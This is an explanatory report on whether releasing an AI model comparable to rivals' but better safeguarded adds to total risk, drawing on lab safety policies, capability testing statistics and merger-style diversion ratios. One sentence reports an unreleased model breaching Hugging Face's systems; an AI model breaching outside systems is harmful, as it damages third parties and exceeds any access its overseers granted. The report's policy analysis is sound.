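# Does releasing an AI model comparable to rivals' models replace riskier use or add to the risk?

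## The claim that a comparable, safer release adds no risk

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build general-purpose AI models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Before each release, a company has to judge whether the model could help someone do serious harm, or do harm itself. Developers sometimes argue that a release adds no risk because a rival already sells a model that can do the same things and the new model has stronger protections.

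Suppose a developer has a model whose knowledge of biology might help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A rival already sells a model with similar knowledge, and users can bypass its filters fairly easily. The developer has built stronger filters and monitors for abuse, but it cannot prove that these safeguards would stop a determined person, or that the model's help would make no difference to one. If the developer withholds its model, its potential customers, including the few with bad intentions, will keep using the rival's. By comparison, the release looks harmless and perhaps even useful.

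The case is invented, but Anthropic (2026) reported similar uncertainty about biology in the post announcing version 3.0 of its safety policy, calling it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model's risk is low, but the tests are not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. This was partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end, so a developer that waits for proof may get it only for an older model.

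### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from causing harm: refusals, misuse filters, monitoring, access limits, and protection of the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide how to handle its models' most dangerous capabilities, separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own. A model can have better safeguards than a rival's against one of these risks and worse safeguards against the other.

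A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given way. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective July 8, 2026, makes industry-wide recommendations in much this form. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. The developer in the opening case either has no such argument or has one with a gap.

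Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a world with the model and a chosen baseline without it. Developers choose different baselines, sometimes within one document. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability by how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did, and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement relative to the productivity of its own researchers in 2024. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers what a team would need in a world that had only the best models of 2023. A developer that defends a comparable release uses its rivals' current models as the baseline. The same new model can therefore have a large marginal risk against the 2021 baseline and almost none against today's. A claim that the marginal risk is small can't be assessed until the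 speaker names the baseline, and people disagree about which baseline to use.

"Without the model" also has two possible meanings. The model might never have existed, or the developer might have it but not sell it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. A model can cause harm in the earlier stages too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Keeping a finished model off the market does not reduce that kind of risk, so the right baseline for a release decision is a world in which the developer has the model but does not sell it.

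### How the developers put it

Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean the argument that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is more careful than "adds no risk", because a release with relatively lower risk can still add some. The argument also depends heavily on the word "unavoidably", which treats the risk from other developers as fixed. If a release led a rival to rush out its next model, part of that rival's risk would have been avoidable, and the comparison would have left it out. Anthropic requires extra analysis and approvals for decisions that rely on the argument, and it commits to saying so when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even though its marginal contribution may be small.

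The policy's introduction gives the reasoning behind this, which has changed since earlier versions. Under those versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. That commitment applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic now describes the situation as a collective action problem, because total risk depends on several developers. If one of them paused to work on safety while others went on training and deploying without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also gave a practical reason in its February post, writing that the strongest protections might be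 impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes its highest standard for the security of model weights as "currently not possible".

This is a conjecture, and Anthropic presents it as one, using the word "could" in its policy and remarking that the situation has not yet arisen. It also concerns pausing development, which is a much bigger step than holding back one model. The two mechanisms it names, who sets the pace and who gets to do safety research, don't involve customers moving from a riskier product to a safer one. A company could keep a single model off the market for a few months and still have its laboratories.

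Anthropic does not treat the argument as a reason never to slow down. In April it clarified, in its log of changes to the policy, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company postponed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen security and alignment, and its chief executive wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. A six-week delay is not the pause that the introduction warns against, and it does not test whether the world becomes less safe when a careful developer waits.

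OpenAI starts from the same observation but draws a different conclusion. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI considers the case in which another developer releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. That would raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI could reduce risk with its own safeguards. If OpenAI could rigorously confirm that this had happened, it might lower the safeguards it requires of itself, on certain conditions. A less prominent provision is closer to the opening case. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether the safeguards on an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments along with the model's capability, the associated harms and the strength of the safeguards.

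Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach and after concluding that Astra, a model still in preparation, might have reached the critical level of cybersecurity capability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level under the existing framework.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

These texts contain at least three different claims. The first is that releasing a safer, comparable model lowers total risk, or at least does not raise it. The following chapters examine this claim, which this report calls the release claim. The second claim is that a developer adds little risk by lowering its own safeguards to near a rival's level. The third and broadest is that a company is justified in building frontier AI at all.

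The release claim is about whether to sell a model or keep it back. OpenAI's section on marginal risk is about how heavily to protect a model, so the natural baseline is the same model with the heavier protection. In a hypothetical case, the rival's filters stop half of all attempts at serious misuse and the developer's stop 95 percent. If the developer relaxed its filters until they stopped 55 percent, its model would still be safer than the rival's, but nine times as many attempts on it would succeed (45 in a hundred instead of 5). This does real damage if the people the stricter filters turn away give up, but little if they go on to succeed with the rival's model, because the stricter filters were then preventing little misuse.

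A safer release reduces misuse only if some of the people it blocks do not return to the rival's model, while lowering its safeguards is nearly harmless only if almost all of them do. A developer therefore cannot cite the same people as evidence that its strong safeguards reduce misuse and that weakening them would change nothing. It can consistently make the more modest claim that the release adds no misuse while also claiming that lowering its safeguards would be nearly harmless, because blocked users who return to the rival leave total misuse unchanged.

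The case for taking part in frontier development uses a very different baseline, a world in which the company had never entered the field or had left it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this case several times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Because many actors can build AI, he wrote, how they build it matters enormously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead a second race, towards good safety practice, and so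 draws other companies into both. He considers even the leading safety standard woefully inadequate, and adds that a company can set an example from second place.

His objection is strong against the case for participation, which cannot take rivals' models as given, because competition between the companies is part of why those models exist in their present form. It is weaker against the release claim. By the time a developer has a finished model, the rival's product is already on sale, so the release can influence rivals only in what they do next. Whether a release adds to the risk is therefore a separate question from whether the company should have been founded.

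### The five premises

The release claim rests on five premises:

1. The new model is comparable to a rival's: its dangerous capabilities do not meaningfully exceed those of a model already available.
2. It has better safeguards than the rival's model.
3. Most of its use is substitution, that is, use that replaces use of a riskier rival's model.
4. The harms at stake fall when use moves from the riskier model to the safer one.
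5. The release has no harmful effects elsewhere. It does not bring dangerous capabilities sooner (acceleration) or spread them to developers, states or groups that lacked them (diffusion), and it does not make rivals behave worse.

Even if all five premises hold as worded, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because "most" doesn't specify how large a share of the new model's users must come from the rival. Suppose the rival's model leads to 10 harmful incidents a year per million users, and the new model leads to 8. If the new model attracts a million users, 600,000 from the rival and 400,000 who had used nothing similar, the rival's incidents fall by 6 and the new model adds 8, for a net increase of 2. If the new model led to only 4 incidents per million users, the total would fall by 2. For the total to fall, the share of users who come from the rival has to exceed the new model's harm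 rate divided by the rival's, which is 80% in the first case and 40% in the second. A developer with only slightly better safeguards therefore needs nearly all its users to come from the rival.

With that number filled in, the premises are sufficient for the claim. None is strictly necessary, since each can be false in some ways without making the claim false.

A new model that is less capable of dangerous things than the rival's does not weaken the claim, except that fewer of the rival's users may switch to it. If the new model is more capable, the claim has a serious problem, because the baseline contains no equivalent harm for the release to displace. Good enough safeguards might still contain the extra capability, but the developer would need a safety case to show that they do, and the developer in the opening case could not produce one.

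The claim can hold even if the new model's safeguards are only as good as its rivals'. If all of the new model's use would otherwise have gone to an equally risky rival, the release leaves total risk unchanged. But any market expansion, meaning use that would not have happened with any other model, then adds risk that no reduction elsewhere offsets.

If a new model is so safe that additional use adds practically no risk, the claim holds even if the model replaces no riskier use. But a developer that could demonstrate this could defend its model in absolute terms, without mentioning its rivals. For a developer that cannot, the argument depends largely on whether the new users would otherwise have used a riskier model. That depends on the alternatives available to customers, which better engineering does not settle.

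The premise about harms tends to hold for some harms but not others. Mistakes in everyday use become rarer when people switch to a model that makes fewer of them. The risk of theft doesn't fall in the same way, because a second set of dangerous weights gives thieves a second target however customers are split between the two companies. When the premise fails for some harms, the claim covers only the rest, and if the gravest harm is excluded, the claim may be true but of little use.

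A release can also have good effects elsewhere, since a rival might copy its better safeguards. The claim can survive bad effects if users switching from riskier products reduce risk by more. But this premise is a greater weakness in the claim than the others, for two reasons. If the rest of the argument shows only that the release leaves risk unchanged, any bad effect elsewhere means that it adds risk. The damage also isn't limited by the number of users. A release that drew all its customers from a riskier product could still raise total risk if it brought the next generation of models forward by enough.

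A critic who has refuted one premise, or a developer who has established four, therefore still needs some idea of how large the effects are to show whether the claim is true.

### "Adds no risk", "lowers risk" and "is acceptable"

Developers and their critics often confuse adding no risk with reducing risk. Suppose that, before a release, the chance that someone uses AI to cause a disaster in the coming year is 2 percent. If the chance is still 2 percent afterwards, the release has added no risk, but it hasn't reduced it either. A developer that advertises a safety benefit is then claiming more than it has shown.

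If the chance falls to 1.9 percent, the release lowers risk but may still be unacceptable, for two reasons. First, the remaining risk may be too high. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and few people would accept a 1.9 percent chance of that each year. Second, there may be a better option. Selling the model only to vetted customers might have lowered the chance to 1.7 percent, but a comparison between full release and no release leaves that option out.

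A release doesn't have to lower the risk to be acceptable. One that raised it from 2 percent to 2.001 percent might be acceptable if the model did enough good in medicine or in defence against cyberattacks. Deciding that requires a judgment about the benefits and about who bears the danger, which a measurement of marginal risk doesn't provide.

The developers' own procedures treat these questions separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its *Preparedness Framework*, makes "systemic risk acceptance determination" its own step after risks are identified and analysed. Anthropic promises to use the reports it publishes every three to six months to analyse the absolute risk left after its protections and then explain whether the benefits justify it. It adds a comparison with competitors when it has determined that the absolute risk from such systems across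 the industry is high and it relies partly on that comparison to go ahead.

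## Whether the new model is really comparable and better safeguarded

A developer can examine its own model in detail but usually sees a rival's model only as a customer would, which makes the first two premises hard to check. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) divide the check into three steps in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). A developer has to establish that the rival's model has reached a certain level of dangerous capability, that the rival protects it less well, and that the developer's own decision would not meaningfully increase total risk.

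The brief discusses companies that want to lower their safeguards because a rival's are weaker. A company that wants to release a model needs the same facts about the rival, as well as a sound estimate of its own model's capability. When the brief appeared in October 2025, the companies' safety frameworks did not explain how the companies would carry out any of the three steps.

### Estimating capability

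Overestimating a rival's model is the dangerous mistake. If a developer wrongly believes that the rival's model has some ability, its own model may be the first to offer that ability, and there is then no riskier use to replace. A developer that underestimates its own model runs the same risk.

Developers find even their own models hard to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before it had worked out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it liked. Anthropic had trained both models itself, and it would know much less about a rival's model.

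Much of what a developer knows about a rival comes from model cards, research papers and press releases. Williams and colleagues warn that these can be incomplete, rely on tests that don't match the developer's own, or exaggerate performance. A rival that oversells its model to customers also gives competitors convenient evidence that the dangerous capability is already on the market.

Customers want a model that is better than the rival's, so a developer's marketing is also in tension with its safety argument, which depends on the model being no more dangerous. Both claims can be true if the model is better only at harmless kinds of work. But the developer then has to show which kinds of work have improved, and a general statement that the two models are about equal doesn't do that.

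When Anthropic released Opus 4, it could not tell whether the model was dangerous enough to need the stricter protections, so it applied them. A developer that defends a release by pointing to a rival's model handles the same kind of doubt differently, by assuming that the dangerous capability is already available.

### What a small test can show

Independent testers can reduce the bias, but their results are often noisy. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack on a computer network in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

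Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally good. In that case, every way of distributing the 9 successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely. There are 167,960 ways to do so, and in 62,120 of them one of the models gets at least six successes. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.37, far above the customary significance threshold of 0.05.

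The test does not show that the models are equal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in success rates (by Newcombe's method) extends from 12 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 points in Mythos Preview's. If the true success rates were 60 and 30 percent, an experiment with ten runs of each model would produce a statistically significant result only about 12 percent of the time. The testers would need nearly 50 runs of each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size.

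To show that two models are comparable, a developer has to decide beforehand the largest lead it would consider harmless and collect enough data to rule out a larger one. If both models had true success rates of about 45 percent and the developer set that limit at ten percentage points, it would need about 300 runs of each model for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a larger lead. It would also have to explain why a ten-point lead in network attacks is harmless.

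It also matters which model is the new one, because the premise only requires that the new model not be *more* dangerous. These 20 runs are fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 is not far ahead of Mythos Preview on this task, since the interval limits its lead to about 12 points, but they provide no evidence against Mythos Preview being far ahead of GPT-5.5.

More runs would not fix every problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Compared with a hypothetical rival whose time horizon is 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well behind on the lowest figure and well ahead on the other two, so a developer free to choose the figure could defend either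 conclusion.

### Equal averages and unequal dangers

A common measure for all developers would help, and OpenAI has proposed one. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's logarithmic scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. OpenAI expects another set of major new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

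If that forecast is right, a gap of 0.06 could separate an ordinary competitor from a model with abilities nobody has sold before. Pachocki also listed serious weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different training data and test sets, perplexity does not translate directly into performance on particular tasks, and step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI calculated its values on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI recommends using perplexity only alongside other evaluations.

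A single overall score can also miss differences in risk, even if it is measured perfectly. For example, two hypothetical models could both average 60 out of 100 across chemistry, biology and computer security. The rival scores 60 in each, while the new model scores 45 in chemistry, 45 in security and 90 in biology. For someone who wants to make a pathogen, the new model is far better than the rival, and its weakness in chemistry doesn't reduce that danger.

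A new model has to be compared, in each field, with the strongest model its users already have access to. That may be one company's model for biology and another's for cyberattacks. Even a new model that leads in no field can add to the risk if someone combines it with a model that has different strengths.

### Comparing safeguards as deployed

Underestimating a rival's safeguards makes the case for release look stronger than it is, and Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect this mistake. Companies keep some protections confidential, a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them, and different techniques can achieve the same result. Companies also appear to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own safeguards, let alone anyone else's.

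A developer knows all of its own safeguards and will naturally count them, but it can see only some of a rival's. That difference alone can make its own model look better protected, even without self-interest. For example, in October 2024 Anthropic planned several layers of safeguards for its more dangerous models: access controls, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of completed answers, and a procedure for finding and patching new ways around the filters. A competitor with an ordinary account could observe something of the access controls and filters, but very little of the monitoring or patching, and nothing of how well Anthropic protects the model's weights from theft.

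OpenAI acknowledged in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

Rivals can cooperate to learn more. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and Williams and colleagues cite the exercise as something that could support these assessments. The companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models to run the tests, which is reasonable for studying how models behave when nothing external stops them. But the results don't show how well either company's product resists abuse with all its protections switched on.

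The claim that a new release is comparable and better safeguarded is about the whole product, including who can use it. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to find and exploit security flaws, and sells it only to vetted customers who do authorised security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. A tester who counted refusals would probably rate such a model as poorly safeguarded, because its customers pay for help with exploits. Its main protection is that OpenAI limits who gets an account. A rival that offered the same capability to everybody, behind a strict filter, might refuse more requests and still expose the public to more danger.

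Most published comparisons of refusals use a fixed set of requests, but a person who wants to cause a catastrophe can keep trying, so resistance to determined users needs to be assessed separately. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the company's monitoring catches the person after ten attempts and keeps them out, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The chance of success can therefore differ by a factor of six between two products with identical filters, depending on whether the company catches and excludes such users. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts aren't independent and people learn from their failures.

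The safety case that Anthropic recommends for known chemical and biological weapons would probably have to meet a standard of this kind, by showing that the measures are difficult to circumvent "reliably, sustainably". Anthropic expects to meet that standard but declines to guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. A comparison between the developer's filters and a rival's may be out of date within a few months, because the effectiveness of either can change.

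Outside assessors may eventually be better able to judge a model's safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their work could show how good OpenAI's protections are. To establish that those protections are better than a rival's, assessors would need similar access to the rival, and both companies would have to let them publish results that others can compare.

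### Showing that total risk does not meaningfully rise

A developer with perfect information about both models would still have to decide what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. OpenAI's condition for lowering its safeguards is that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". Until 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to a "small" increase. Neither term is defined numerically.

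This vagueness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The study assessed written frameworks, which may differ from what companies do, and it predates the current version of Anthropic's policy. But a company can hardly show that an increase in risk is within its limit if it has not stated that limit.

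It is convenient for a developer to underestimate its own contribution to the risk, because safeguards and delayed releases both cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Williams and colleagues also expect internal biases to make companies overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', and they think competitive pressure could make this worse.

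Experience would correct such a bias very slowly, if at all. If a release raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 2.2 percent, that would mean one additional disaster every 500 years on average. No company would notice this mistake from its own record, so it could repeat the mistake with every model.

A developer with an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of the three steps right would get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Its mistakes are also unlikely to cancel out, because it has a commercial interest in overrating the rival's capability and underrating both the rival's safeguards and its own effect on total risk. Each of these errors makes a release look safer than it is, whereas some random errors would lead the developer to hold back a harmless model.

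Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, and the idea is not absurd in itself. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But an AI developer may choose to compare its model with a rival's because the rival's is less safe. Transport companies also have to convince regulators, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may relax its precautions because a competitor has killed more people.

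### Released, announced or only expected

The opening case assumed that the rival's model was already on sale. But developers often decide whether to release a model while a rival's comparable model is still in testing, or when they only expect one. Several companies' policies differ on whether such a model counts, as the excerpts collected by Williams and colleagues and the current text of Anthropic's policy show.

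| Policy | Which rival models can count |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Models that have passed a danger threshold or are on track to pass it imminently |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Those of "relevant competitors", compared with Anthropic's current and future models |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Models that another company has developed or released, once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security |
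| Microsoft, February 2025 | Tools that are currently available, including open-weight models |

OpenAI's post announcing its framework differs slightly from the framework. The post describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, while the framework's clause also covers a rival that only develops one.

The claim that a release replaces riskier use depends on the rival's model already being on sale, because nobody can switch away from a product that isn't yet available. If the rival's equivalent arrives three months after the new model, the new model is the only source of its most dangerous capabilities for those three months, and any misuse of them adds to the risk. The developer also cannot test a rival's unreleased model, so it has to rely on announcements and rumours to judge that model's capabilities and safeguards.

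Expected models can also be delayed. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. A competitor that had used that model as its baseline would have been comparing its product with one that customers could not buy.

A model can also be available to some people and not to others. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access, so the model became part of the baseline only for approved users. If another company had put an equally capable model on general sale that month, it could not have argued that an amateur with bad intentions and no access to Mythos Preview already had the equivalent, even if the two models had scored the same on tests.

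In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It may have moved from a restricted release to a general one because its safeguards were stronger, because the balance of capabilities was different, or because rivals' models had caught up in the meantime. Only the last reason is the argument discussed here, and we can't infer from the dates which reason applied. To justify a general release in June with that argument, a developer would have to identify a rival's model that the general public could use in June and compare the two models in every field where the new one might be dangerous.

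### What Anthropic and OpenAI require of themselves

When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a comparison with rivals to go ahead, it must address four subjects in its regular Risk Report:

- what it knows about how its current and future models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
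- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
- what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as approval from the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy. The Trust is an independent body that can elect board members.

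These requirements are substantial and would make it harder for a company to use the argument casually, but they have gaps. If Anthropic judged that the industry-wide risk was not high, a comparison could influence its decision without triggering any of them. And because not every release comes with a Risk Report, the public might not see the justification until months after the model went on sale.

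The standard of evidence is a weaker point. In a separate appendix, Anthropic promises that if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety argument. It also promises to match its competitors' protections on such models if it has "strong evidence" that all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. To defend a release by comparison, however, it only has to set out "what we know" about its competitors. Anthropic can therefore lack the evidence that would trigger its cautious commitments and still use the comparison to justify a release. It remains free to be more cautious than its commitments require.

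GovAI's review of version 3.0 raised a related concern about incentives. If Anthropic had kept both its old promise to pause and the clause that let it lower its safeguards when rivals fell short, it would have had a reason to argue that it added little to the risk even when that wasn't true. GovAI preferred the new policy's openness but objected that Anthropic still largely reports on itself, "grading its own homework".

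OpenAI's written policy sets a higher bar. Before lowering its safeguards because of a rival, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's protections are weaker and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. It is hard to see how OpenAI could confirm a rival's weaker protections today, since it admitted in November that it makes decisions without knowing other laboratories' standards. However, the conditions apply only when OpenAI adjusts its requirements, so a release that met the usual requirements could take rivals' models into account without OpenAI acknowledging this publicly.

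A company may have a policy that permits the argument without ever having used it. For Anthropic, evidence of use would be a Risk Report that contains the four additional analyses and records the approval of the board and the trust. For OpenAI, it would be a public statement that the company has lowered its requirements. A system card, the document a developer publishes about an individual model, could also contain the argument less formally, for example as a remark that similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. Such a remark would be weaker evidence, because a developer can mention rivals' models without having relied on them to justify the release.

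Several of OpenAI's known decisions in 2026 went in the other direction. When it rated Astra as critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for the release. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it described as a real competitive disadvantage. It also attributed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to its own safety standards.

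## Where the new model's users come from

Even if a developer could show that its new model is comparable to a rival's and better protected, releasing it could still add to the risk. The safer model reduces harm only when people use it instead of something riskier, and the third premise is that most users do.

Substitution is use of the new model that replaces use of a rival's. For example, a programmer might cancel one company's coding assistant and do the same work with the new model. Market expansion is use by people who would otherwise have used no AI for the task, such as a shopkeeper who starts writing advertisements with the new model. Some use is neither, because it replaces use of the developer's own older model. The diversion share is the fraction of the new model's use that is substitution.

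Some people use several competing products at once, which economists call multihoming. They may ask the new model some questions they would have asked a rival's model and others they would not have asked at all, so the diversion share has to count uses, not people. The share also compares use after the release with what would have happened if the developer had withheld the model, rather than with use in the month before. If a rival's customer was about to double their use of the rival's model and does the extra work with the new model instead, that work counts as substitution even though the rival's usage figures never fell.

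### The diversion ratio in merger control

Competition authorities ask a similar question when two firms with competing products want to merge. If the maker of Brand A raises its price, some of the customers it loses buy Brand B. As the economist Carl Shapiro explained, a firm that owns both brands keeps those customers, so the price rise becomes more profitable. The incentive to raise the price is strongest when many of A's customers consider B their second choice.

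Shapiro introduced the diversion ratio to measure this. When a product loses sales because its price has risen, Qiu, Sawada and Sheu define the ratio as the percentage of those lost sales that a competing product gains. In an example from Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, product A loses 100 units of sales after a 5 percent price rise, of which B gains 30 and C gains 70. The diversion ratios are therefore 30 percent to B and 70 percent to C.

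We can apply the idea to a release by asking how much of the new model's use would go to rivals if it were taken off the market. A ratio measured from a small price rise could give the wrong answer, because a small rise drives away only the least attached customers. Withdrawing the model would affect all its users, including people for whom no rival is a good replacement.

*The Diversion Story* (ten Kate and Niels, 2014) also distinguishes two meanings of the ratio. One is the fraction of customers leaving A who switch to B, and the other is B's extra sales as a fraction of A's lost sales. Suppose that 100 people each make 10 requests a day with the new model. Without it, 60 of them would use a rival's model, but only for 5 requests a day each because they like it less. The diversion ratio is 60 percent by customers and 30 percent by use (300 requests out of 1,000). If harm depends on the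 number of requests, 30 percent is the right figure, and a company that counted customers would overstate by a factor of two how much use of rivals' models its own model replaces.

Market shares are easy to look up, but dividing a model's users among its rivals in proportion to those shares assumes that every user would otherwise go to a rival. This sets the diversion share at 100 percent, whatever the true figure. Vassallo, in *The Use of Proportional Market Shares as Estimates of Diversion Ratios*, used a model of demand to show that such estimates are significantly too high unless the analyst adjusts for customers who leave the market altogether.

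### The break-even rule

Let U be the number of uses of the new model, r_N the expected harm per use of it, r_R the expected harm per use of the rivals' models it replaces, and d the diversion share. The new model causes U × r_N of harm. It also displaces d × U uses of rivals' models, which would have caused d × U × r_R. The change in total harm is the difference:

U·r_N − d·U·r_R = U(r_N − d·r_R)

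Harm falls only if d is greater than r_N/r_R. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of uses, so a more popular release changes harm by a larger amount but in the same direction.

In an invented example, a new model has 100 million sessions and 2 harmful events per million sessions, while rivals' models have 4 per million. The break-even diversion share is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Diversion share | Events on the new model | Events avoided on rivals' models | Change in total |
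|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 120 | +80 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 320 | −120 |

In all three rows the new model is twice as safe as its rivals, yet the release can prevent 120 harmful events or add 80. If the model were ten times as safe, a diversion share just above 0.1 would be enough for the release to reduce the total number of harmful events.

The threshold is also sensitive to errors in estimating the rivals' rate. A developer that believes this rate is 4 per million when it is 2.5 will aim for a diversion share of 0.5 when it needs 0.8. An error of this size would not be surprising, since developers have trouble observing their rivals' safeguards.

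Merger analysis has a similar threshold. *The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers* describes a "critical diversion ratio" above which a merger is likely to raise prices despite its cost savings. High diversion is a warning sign in a merger, whereas a developer releasing a model hopes for it.

The rule assumes that each use of the new model carries some average risk, so it does not cover harms that don't scale with use, such as the theft of a model's weights. r_R also has to be the risk of the use that moves to the new model. If it is mainly a rival's most careful customers who leave, their switching prevents little harm, and the rival's average rate overstates the benefit.

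### Safer rivals, price cuts and users who keep both models

The new model may draw users away from safer rivals. In the example, suppose 80 million of the 100 million sessions still come from rivals, but only 30 million of them come from the model with 4 harmful events per million. The other 50 million come from a more cautious company's model with 1 per million. The release then avoids 120 + 50 = 170 events and causes 200, so harm rises by 30 events despite a diversion share of 0.8. The break-even rule here requires r_R to be the average over all the displaced use, about 2.1 per million, which raises the threshold to 0.94.

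Rivals may also cut their prices. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a theoretical model in which a company facing a cheap open-weight competitor does best to lower its prices for mid-range users, who might otherwise leave or split their use between the two. If a price cut won back 40 million of the 80 million sessions that the new model drew from rivals in the original example, the new model would keep 60 million sessions, 40 million of them drawn from rivals, and its release would prevent 40 events instead of 120. If the lower price instead brought the rival 30 million sessions from people who had not used AI before, those sessions would cause 120 events and cancel the release's entire benefit.

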